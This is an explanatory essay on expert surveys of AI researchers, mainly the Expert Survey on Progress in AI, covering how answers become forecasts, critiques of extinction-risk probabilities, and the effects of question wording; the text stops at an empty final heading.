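# Expert surveys on AI as one source of evidence alongside economic models and structured forecasts

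## What an expert survey on AI asks and how the answers become a forecast

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) regularly answer surveys about when machines will be able to do some particular thing, or everything, and whether the result will be good or bad for people. The longest-running of these is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

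The survey's best-known figure is the year by which respondents, taken together, gave even odds to machines outperforming humans at every task. In the 2023 round, that year was 2047. About half of the respondents behind that figure never named a year.

### Probabilities, medians and curves

A respondent who gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 is reporting a subjective probability, which is the strength of her own belief on a scale from 0 to 100%. Anyone can check the chance of rolling a six by rolling the die many times, but the years up to 2027 can't be repeated to check her number. Two well-informed people can also give different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake.

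Researchers often summarize many such numbers with the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. One ESPAI question has respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of very advanced AI on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports a median of 5% for that worst outcome and a mean, or ordinary average, of 9%. The mean is higher because some people gave much larger numbers (one in ten gave 25% or more), which raised the mean but not the median.

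A question about when a milestone will arrive needs more than one number as an answer, because someone might think the milestone possible within five years, likely within thirty, and still in some doubt after fifty. A cumulative probability curve shows all of these judgments. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve at any year is the chance that the milestone has arrived by then, so the curve never falls. Forecasters often call the year at which it crosses 50% a median too, but "50% year" is clearer, since this is the middle of one spread of dates and not the answer of the middle respondent. ESPAI's headline years are the 50% years of an aggregate forecast, which is a single curve built from many people's answers.

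Expert surveys, economic models and forecasting panels produce forecasts in different ways. In an expert survey, researchers send many specialists the same questionnaire once and summarise the answers, but don't later score them for accuracy. An economic model uses equations to link inputs, such as research effort or the share of tasks that machines can do, to outputs such as economic growth. The modeller chooses values for the inputs and calculates the outputs. The organisers of a forecasting panel repeatedly ask the same selected people precise questions, with rules for settling each one, and score their forecasts as the answers become known.

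What counts as an expert survey is a little unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) among the expert surveys. But LEAP, as Murphy and colleagues describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), tracks the beliefs of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month rather than surveying them once.

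### Who gets the form

ESPAI surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences, because that is where most machine-learning research appears. The 2016 and 2022 rounds used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). For that round, Grace and her team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, but messages to 1,607 of those people bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459, 2,778 (15%) responded.

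Respondents need only have published a recent paper to qualify. Nobody checks whether they have made forecasts before or thought much about where AI is going. In 2023, only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

The invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong worries about AI, or strong impatience with those worries, would have less reason to opt in or out. In a small experiment, Grace and colleagues offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a pilot group of 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group.

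Whether a 15% response rate is low depends on the comparison. Hamilton (2003) found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but the same analysis implies a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts, a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues recruited in a similar way to ESPAI's 2023 round and got 53% more respondents, but had a response rate of 4%.

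The survey takes about 15 minutes, which isn't long enough for everything Grace wants to ask, so the software assigns most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Each result therefore comes from well under the full 2,778 respondents. The main timing question, for example, had 1,714 usable answers in 2023. Because the assignment is random, the people who see a question are still a fair sample of all respondents. On average, 96% of the people who reached an ordinary question answered it.

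### What the timing questions ask

Some of the timing questions in the 2023 survey covered 39 narrow tasks, including folding laundry, building a payment-processing website from scratch, and writing a song that listeners could not distinguish from a real one by a star such as Taylor Swift. Each respondent was asked about four tasks. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in under a year, if the lab chose to. The aggregate forecast gave most of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The furthest off was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which reached a 50% chance at 27 years.

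Two further questions ask about everything at once, and they supply the headline dates.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is one that machines could carry out better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both cases respondents are to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They are also to "think feasibility, not adoption". Surgery would count as automatable if machines could outperform every surgeon, even if hospitals kept employing human surgeons. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question follows questions about four particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and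 a request to name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Although the definitions sound nearly equivalent, the 50% year for FAOL in the 2023 aggregate was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI.

ESPAI's definition of HLMI sets a very high bar, and even specialists misquote it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes ESPAI's HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That condition is much weaker because it drops "every" and the cost comparison, and requires only typical human performance.

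### From three answers to a curve

Every timing question has two framings, and a random half of respondents gets each one throughout the survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event happening. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it will happen within each of three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last horizon is 40 years because of a mistake in an earlier round, which Grace's team has kept so that the rounds stay comparable. The fixed-years group tends to give later dates.

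Either way, each person ends up with three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reports median answers for FAOL of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

Suppose an invented respondent in the fixed-probabilities half types 5, 20 and 50 years for HLMI. The team first cleans the data. If a respondent types "2033" where the form wants a number of years, the team subtracts 2023 and records 10. If a respondent writes "never", the team enters 100 million years. The team throws out any answer in which the probabilities go down over time, because a cumulative chance cannot fall. In 2023, 196 people gave such an answer at least once.

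Her three points then have to become a full curve. Grace and colleagues use a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. The chance that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years is

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

where $k$ sets the shape of the climb, $\theta$ stretches or squeezes it in time, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. Fitting means choosing the $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the curve as near as possible to the respondent's three points.

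For the invented respondent, $k=1.5$ and $\theta=17$ years fit well. The curve gives 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 88% after 50, where she said 90%. It can't match all three of her answers exactly because it has only two adjustable numbers. It also gives probabilities that she didn't provide, such as 24% after 10 years and 81% after 40.

A second invented respondent, more doubtful, is in the fixed-years half and answers 3%, 9% and 26% for 10, 20 and 40 years. A gamma curve with $k=2$ and $\theta=40$ fits his answers closely. It reaches 50% at about 67 years, well beyond the 40-year horizon that was the longest he was asked about, so his 50% year comes entirely from the fitted curve.

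The team would combine the two curves by averaging their heights at each point in time. After 20 years, her curve is at 50% and his is at 9%, so the average is just under 30%. After 40 years, the average is about 53%. The combined curve crosses 50% between 36 and 37 years out. This is earlier than the midpoint of their two 50% years (20 and 67), because most of the rise in her curve comes before his has risen much. The same calculation with 1,714 curves gave a 50% year of 2047.

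The full curve contains more information than its 50% year. The 2023 HLMI aggregate, for example, reached 10% as early as 2027. Tom Adamczewski, in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends reporting at least two points on the curve rather than only the 50% year, so that readers can see that the forecast is a spread of dates.

### The four rounds

| Round | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI |
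|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | none on AI Impacts' overview page |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so it went from 45 years away to 38. (*2022 AI expert survey results*, the first report on the 2022 round, gives 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning later shifted the date by a year.) In the 2023 survey, the date moved 13 years closer. The obvious explanation is that this survey came after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also drew on six venues instead of two, but the wider pool doesn't seem to account for the jump, because respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample where Grace and colleagues checked.

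The results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey came out in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that expected dates moved earlier again, but the AI Impacts overview page doesn't give a forecast year that would show by how much. The page also describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents it lists for 2023.

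Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that readers should treat forecasts such as the 2047 date as "rough estimates", and that trustworthy quantitative models are better where they exist. In the 2023 paper's discussion of limitations, Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, their respondents are experts in AI with no unusual skill at forecasting. The respondents offer educated guesses, based on knowledge of the subject but not on a tested model or a proven forecasting method. "While unreliable, educated guesses are what we must all rely on," Grace and colleagues write, and they want these guesses to form part of "a broader set of evidence", alongside trends in computer hardware, advances in what AI systems can do, economic analyses and the views of forecasting experts.

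## Whether an educated guess counts as evidence

An unreliable answer can still be evidence. Suppose a witness with poor eyesight tells the police that a getaway car was red. She is at least a little more likely to say "red" if the car was red than if it was another color, so the police have some reason to look for a red car. Likewise, a survey answer is evidence if experts would be more likely to give it in one future than in another.

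### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the chance of getting a particular answer if one future is coming, divided by the chance of getting that answer if a different future is coming.

Take two futures, one in which HLMI arrives by 2050 and one in which it arrives later or never. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a survey has a 60% chance of producing a 50% year before 2050 if the early future is coming, and a 40% chance if the late one is. The likelihood ratio of such a result is 60/40, or 1.5. To use it, a reader multiplies the odds she held before seeing the survey by the ratio:

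$$\frac{P(\text{early}\mid\text{answer})}{P(\text{late}\mid\text{answer})}=\frac{P(\text{early})}{P(\text{late})}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{early})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{late})}$$

If she started at 30% for the early future, her odds were 3 to 7. The survey raises them to 4.5 to 7, a probability of 39%. She has moved part of the way towards the survey's forecast, even though this imaginary survey points to the wrong future 40% of the time.

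If researchers would give the same answer whichever future was coming, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 30%, no matter how many people responded. Bias alone doesn't make the ratio 1. If researchers' dates are always ten years too late, anyone who knows this can correct for it and still learn from their answers.

The 60% and the 40% are themselves guesses. For frequent events, researchers can calculate the ratio by counting how often experts were right. HLMI will arrive at most once, so its ratio can't be calculated this way.

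This also distinguishes an educated guess from a random guess, an economic model's output and a scored forecast. A year picked by throwing a dart at a calendar is a random guess with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because the dart has no connection to the future of AI. A researcher who has watched several generations of AI models fail at her test problems and then solve them has relevant knowledge, so her guess plausibly has a ratio above 1, but she can't show how she got from that knowledge to her answer. Anyone can inspect the steps behind an economic model's output and change the inputs. The steps behind a scored forecast may be just as hidden as the researcher's, but other people can use the forecaster's past results on similar questions to estimate how reliable the forecast is.

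### The case for asking anyway

Katja Grace defends the use of researchers' guesses in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025, and she and her colleagues make a similar case in the paper on the 2023 survey. Laid out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Decisions about AI already rest on guesses about the future.
2. No trustworthy quantitative model covers the most important questions.
3. AI researchers know the technology and how fast it has moved.
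4. So their stated guesses are often better than the unstated guesses that decision-makers would otherwise rely on.

The premise that decisions rest on guesses is hard to dispute. A government that rushes a technology is betting that the benefits will outweigh the harms, and one that regulates it carefully or waits is making a different bet. But some decisions need a more confident guess than others. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. To agree with them, a government needs only to think that it might one day want such tools. It would need a much more confident guess to use them to slow everyone down. So the premise doesn't imply that every decision needs a number from a survey.

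Plenty of mathematical models exist, but someone has to supply their inputs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, treats irreversible loss of human control as a hazard, meaning the chance each month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't already. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. To set the danger of developing AI at full speed, the paper uses a probability of 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which makes $H=\ln 4\approx 1.386$. A probability of 5% would give a cumulative hazard of about 0.051, 27 times smaller. The equations are useful for comparing fast and slow schedules, but they can't be used to determine which starting probability is right. The second premise holds up well here, but it is weaker for questions about the next year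 or two, where forecasters can extend a measured trend and soon find out whether they were right.

The premise about knowledge is the weakest. Researchers know the technology and how fast it has advanced, but that doesn't mean they know how fast it will advance. On the LEAP panel, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on a benchmark of hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. New models' results soon suggested that this was a substantial underestimate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

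Professional culture may also bias experts' guesses toward later dates. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an account by an academic AI researcher, describes academics at an AI safety event as averse to speculation. It traces this to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. A researcher trained to avoid this may name a later date than she privately expects. Neither problem makes the guesses worthless, since people whose dates are consistently too late may still know which tasks machines will master first. But to correct for the bias, a reader has to know about it and assume it will continue.

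The conclusion combines two comparisons, one between many informed people and a single official, and one between stated and unstated guesses. Others can argue with a stated guess and later check it, which is a clear advantage. But people may not act on what they state. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* mentions researchers who say that AI will surely surpass humans at every cognitive task soon enough, but who "otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

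### The objection that the numbers have no basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Grace that no trustworthy model exists, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that surveying researchers and presenting the aggregate numbers is "misinformative", and that policymakers should ignore the results.

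The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities of extinction to justify policy, particularly policies that restrict what people may do, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They object because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a 5% estimate from some researchers doesn't meet that standard. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic activity or as an aid to private companies. They also think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because forecasters can build up a track record on them.

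One way to justify an estimate is inductively, by drawing on past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

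A deductive justification starts instead from a theory of how something works. Scientists can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, though nobody has ever seen one, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can work out roughly how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computation a human-level machine would need by comparing it with the brain, but this relies on much shakier assumptions than the asteroid calculation and doesn't address whether people could control such a machine.

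That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who can't explain an estimate can't fall back on a good record either, because a record on ordinary events doesn't show whether someone exaggerates rare ones. They imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event, and a forecaster G who is just as good except that she never goes below a floor of $\epsilon$, here 1%. The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below that floor. Under the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, F's average advantage over all questions is of order $\epsilon^2$, or about one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck moves scores by far more than that, so the number of questions needed to see that F is better grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, which here is about a hundred million.

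Averaging many people's answers doesn't remove a bias they share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers share one. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their careers among others who believe it.

Their claim amounts to a likelihood ratio close to 1. They write that the numbers mostly reflect "how much different samples of participants fret about AI". If so, researchers would give much the same answers whether or not disaster was coming.

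### What remains of it

The calculation about F and G is too pessimistic because its figure of a hundred million questions assumes that they answer different ones. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores wherever the true probability is above 1%, most of the luck cancels out, and the requirement drops to roughly a hundred thousand. If someone picks only questions about events with a probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough, which is a lot but not absurd. Still, these questions would be about things like floods and coups, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to forecasting superhuman machines, so the reference class problem remains.

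A more basic reply is that nobody has shown the ratio to be 1. Narayanan and Kapoor show only that it is unknown. Researchers see first-hand how well developers can control current systems, and this seems likely to have at least some bearing on whether developers will control later ones. People disagree about whether it has much bearing, and no survey can resolve that disagreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, their newsletter, Aryeh Englander points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. This is their central disagreement with Grace. She regards leaving AI alone as a bet on the future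 that needs the same support as any other, while they regard it as the default.

Grace and her critics are closer on what a government should do with a survey. Grace recommends more dedicated analysis of the issues survey forecasts raise, rather than acting on the exact numbers, much as police may follow up an anonymous tip that wouldn't be enough for a conviction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against using a median of 5% to justify a ban, but much weaker against using it as a reason to investigate.

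Another reader of the essay raises a problem that neither side answers. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. An overall probability of extinction doesn't contain that information, and it is unclear what prevention efforts the person giving it has assumed.

### Whether a number misleads

Another worry is that under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on how the relevant part of the world works, a single probability may hide how little evidence supports it. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 looks the same as a 50% chance of heads, though much less evidence supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser arguing that two identical risk estimates can have very different implications for a policymaker, depending partly on how sound the evidence is and how widely reasonable people differ.

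Listeners can also misjudge how high a probability is. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about ESPAI. They say that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged access to the future, and masks the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. They cite research in the sociology of technology predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed.

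Probabilities can express uncertainty quite well. A researcher who gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 80 has made it clear that she doesn't know when it will arrive. Words can mislead too, since "a serious risk" could mean 1% to one official and 40% to another. ESPAI's papers show both the spread of individual answers and the aggregate. But newspapers and officials repeat the median without mentioning the spread or that it came from a 15-minute questionnaire, which is misleading.

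### What researchers believe

Researchers' survey answers are much stronger evidence about what researchers believe than about the future of AI. People's beliefs directly affect what they write on a form, so the answers would look very different if few researchers were worried than if many were.

Grace's example is the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about human extinction, which is false even if every forecast in the 2023 survey turns out to be wrong. Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if the lower figure holds for all 2,778 respondents, and none of the more than 15,000 people who didn't respond to the invitation is worried at all, there would still be about 1,050 worried researchers, or one in eighteen of those contacted.

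Some researchers think the questions encourage worry. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that several questions tell respondents to assume HLMI will eventually be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. But the survey also asked, without that assumption, for the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median was 5% or 10% depending on the version of the question.

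The fact that researchers are worried is also evidence about the future. Grace remarks that if nobody in the field were worried, the public would have strong reason to feel reassured. If so, finding worry must be at least slightly alarming, because an observation can only lower a probability if its absence would have raised it. The two effects needn't be the same size. Suppose that many researchers would be worried in 95% of the futures where AI is very dangerous, and in 70% of those where it isn't. Finding no widespread worry would then cut the odds of danger by a factor of six (5/30), while finding it would multiply them by only about 1.4 (95/70). With numbers like these, expert worry is weak evidence of danger, even though its absence would have been good evidence of safety.

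Public statements are enough to show that some experts are worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientist of OpenAI. But people decide whether to sign a statement based on what it says, and the signatures don't show how many of their colleagues read it and disagreed. A survey that contacts everyone on a list and hides its topic can estimate how common a view is.

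Survey answers are evidence only of respondents' views on the question they were asked. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answers that the survey "suggests not". But someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The team sorted the replies into about 50 categories, and even the most common, malicious use, got only 11%. Just 7% named the effect on jobs, so Karanam's reasoning would also imply that AI researchers aren't concerned about jobs. The result is good evidence that existential risk is seldom a researcher's main worry, and it doesn't conflict with ESPAI's finding that a large minority consider it a real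 possibility.

Experts can also be optimistic about AI overall and still worry about it. In the same 2024 survey, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported the most recent result, that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable AI systems. ESPAI's respondents in 2023 were divided over whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity.

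The two surveys asked about different things, so their results don't establish a trend, though opinion may well have shifted. A researcher could want faster progress in AI as a whole and still want to slow work on the most capable systems. How far the new majority can be generalised beyond the people questioned depends on how the organisers chose them and how many declined.

A wish to slow down is also harder to turn into a forecast than a date or a probability. One researcher may want a slower pace because she thinks extinction is likely, another because she thinks extinction is very unlikely but the risk is still too high, and a third because she is worried about jobs. All three would count towards the majority, but they could disagree completely about what will happen.

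## How survey answers change with wording, respondents and analysis

We can't score the 2047 date for HLMI yet, but we can check whether the answers behind it are coherent, meaning consistent with each other. For example, a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. If two answers break a rule like this, at least one of them is wrong, though coherent answers can be wrong too.

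Answers to two of ESPAI's questions fail this test. In 2023, one random group of respondents gave the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Another group gave the probability that people's inability to control AI will cause it, which is only one way it could happen. The narrower question should get the lower number, but Grace and colleagues report a median of 10% for it against 5% for the broader one, and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. With 661 respondents for the narrower question and 1,321 for the broader, the difference in means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it probably isn't chance. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the random split makes the two groups alike, so the wording probably caused the difference, perhaps because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

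### Every task or every occupation

The largest gap in the survey is the 69 years between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, 2047) and full automation of labor (FAOL, 2116). The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Yet occupations seem to consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. FAOL should therefore come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier.

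Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they offer several candidates. People who expect a major disruption to science could coherently give FAOL a later date, because only the HLMI question rules one out. They would have to be very gloomy, though. In Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50%. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, then

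$$P(\text{FAOL by 2051})\ \ge\ P(\text{no disruption})\times P(\text{HLMI by 2051}\mid\text{no disruption})$$

If the left side is 20% and the last term is at least 50%, the chance of no disruption can't be much above 40%. For this explanation to hold, respondents would need to think, on average, that science has roughly a 60% chance of a major disruption within 28 years. Some may think so, but that seems high for an average.

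The questions about particular jobs that precede the FAOL question are a more plausible cause. When respondents named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, roughly their own field. Someone who has just pictured the hardest parts of her own job may well give a later date than someone who has just read "every task". Respondents may also have assumed that "occupation" includes physical work and "task" does not, or considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question excluded adoption.

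These differences all occur together in the survey, so its data can't separate their effects. The peer-reviewed version of the paper adds a third estimate, for which Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for the HLMI date, because the slowest areas will take longer than the median one and the calculation ignores any acceleration.

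### Years or probabilities

The two framings of the timing questions also produce different dates for the same milestone. In 2023, the half of respondents asked with fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the half asked with fixed years put it 34 years away.

The raw answers also differ between the two question formats, so the curve-fitting did not cause the gap. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance in 20 years. In the fixed-years half, the median chance was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. For the automation of retail sales work, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance by 2073, while more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities respondents thought the chance would reach 90% before then.

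Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect in a separate survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors in late 2019. The fixed-probabilities framing gave timelines 57% shorter. The researchers ask anyone citing this result to add that it doesn't survive a correction for the number of variables they tested. When many variables are tested, one may look important by luck. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but the effect also appeared in ESPAI's 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, so luck is not a good explanation.

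The cause is less clear. Asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely may lead respondents to assume that there is such a year. Doubters then have to make the extra effort to write "never", while those in the other half can just enter a low probability. The horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years might also influence which dates people consider reasonable. Zhang and colleagues call for research on the cause and on which framing is more accurate.

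ESPAI gives both framings equal weight, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is better. The combined date, 24 years away, falls between the two answers. If the fixed-years answer turned out to be right, the combined date would be ten years too early.

### Percentages or odds

The largest effect of wording comes from a 2023 survey of college graduates by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Grace and colleagues report that two ways of asking about existential risk from AI produced answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, a gap like the one between 5% and about 1 in 15 million. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the people who gave the low answers had first read examples of improbable events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

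The format and the examples changed together, and readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) disagree about which change lowered the answers. One argues that people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections, so "1 in X" would lower the answers even without the examples. Another expects the examples to matter more, and suggests giving one group percentages with very rare examples and another group odds with everyday ones, such as rolling a die.

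An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among experts because most of them already had a view. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter. An effect a thousand times weaker would still turn an answer of 5% into 1 in 15,000.

Katja Grace doubts that ESPAI's respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and feels she should type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. The many people who answered 10% or 50% would also have to be confused. Grace also notes that respondents who have thought a lot about superhuman machines, and have probably come across other rare risks, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Even if it is real, the lower answers may not be better.

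The point about whole numbers counts against rounding, but people may still have no number in mind until they see the form. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 looks like a small number, and a person who means only "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" might choose it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI are more likely to think about it a lot, which weakens the point about experience. ESPAI's versions of the extinction question all ask for percentages, so comparing them can't show whether the answer format matters. A round that gave a random half of respondents the "1 in X" format would show whether the effect extends to AI researchers.

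### Whether the fall from 2060 to 2047 was sensible

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months. That might mean the date was never reliable, but good forecasters also revise their estimates when they learn something new, and AI researchers learned a lot from the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The size of the fall supports this reading, because it is too large to be sampling luck (Grace and colleagues found p = 0.0001 among the fixed-probabilities respondents). The wording also stayed the same in both rounds. If that wording makes every date ten years too late, the error cancels out when one date is subtracted from the other, so the change can be informative even if both dates are wrong.

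The third is that the shift was selective. The 2023 preprint lists the change for each milestone. Dates for writing a bestselling novel, answering questions that have no settled answer and transcribing speech moved clearly earlier, and so did the date for automating AI research. Truck driving, folding laundry and assembling LEGO sets hardly moved. This is roughly what one would expect from people who had just seen a leap in language models and no comparable leap in robots. (It isn't a perfect fit, since a robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres also moved earlier.)

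The answers look less orderly over a longer period. The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, but the FAOL date went from the late 2130s to 2164, then fell to 2116 in 2023. Grace and colleagues compared dates for 18 narrow tasks with those from 2016, and 15 were later in the newer surveys, even though respondents had seen years of progress. Some of that may be sensible too, because the date for a task expected by 2021 has to move back if nobody had managed it by 2022. It is still hard to find one explanation for all these changes.

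Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey and the 2016 survey produced similar forecasts for human-level machine intelligence but defined it differently. The 2019 respondents put a 50% chance on it by 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 respondents when analysed in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues describe researchers' views as stable. However, the 2019 definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the 2016 definition required them to do every task, and at lower cost as well. The easier milestone should have come sooner, so either researchers had become more pessimistic in the meantime or they paid little attention to the definition. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang's team reworded or altered many of the questions.

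Zhang's team also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, using the original definition, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The combined forecast of these 49 moved from 2062 to 2076. This suggests growing pessimism, but with so few people the change isn't statistically significant.

News can also change answers within a single survey. One AI forecasting survey was still open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, already exceeding the median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

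The shift to an earlier date in 2023 was probably a real response to events, though respondents may have moved too far or not far enough. Several rounds of results could show which. If respondents take proper account of what they know, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. One or two shifts to an earlier date are consistent with this. But if the date kept getting earlier round after round, it would mean that researchers were consistently adjusting too slowly, and readers should expect an earlier date than the one researchers give.

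### Who answers

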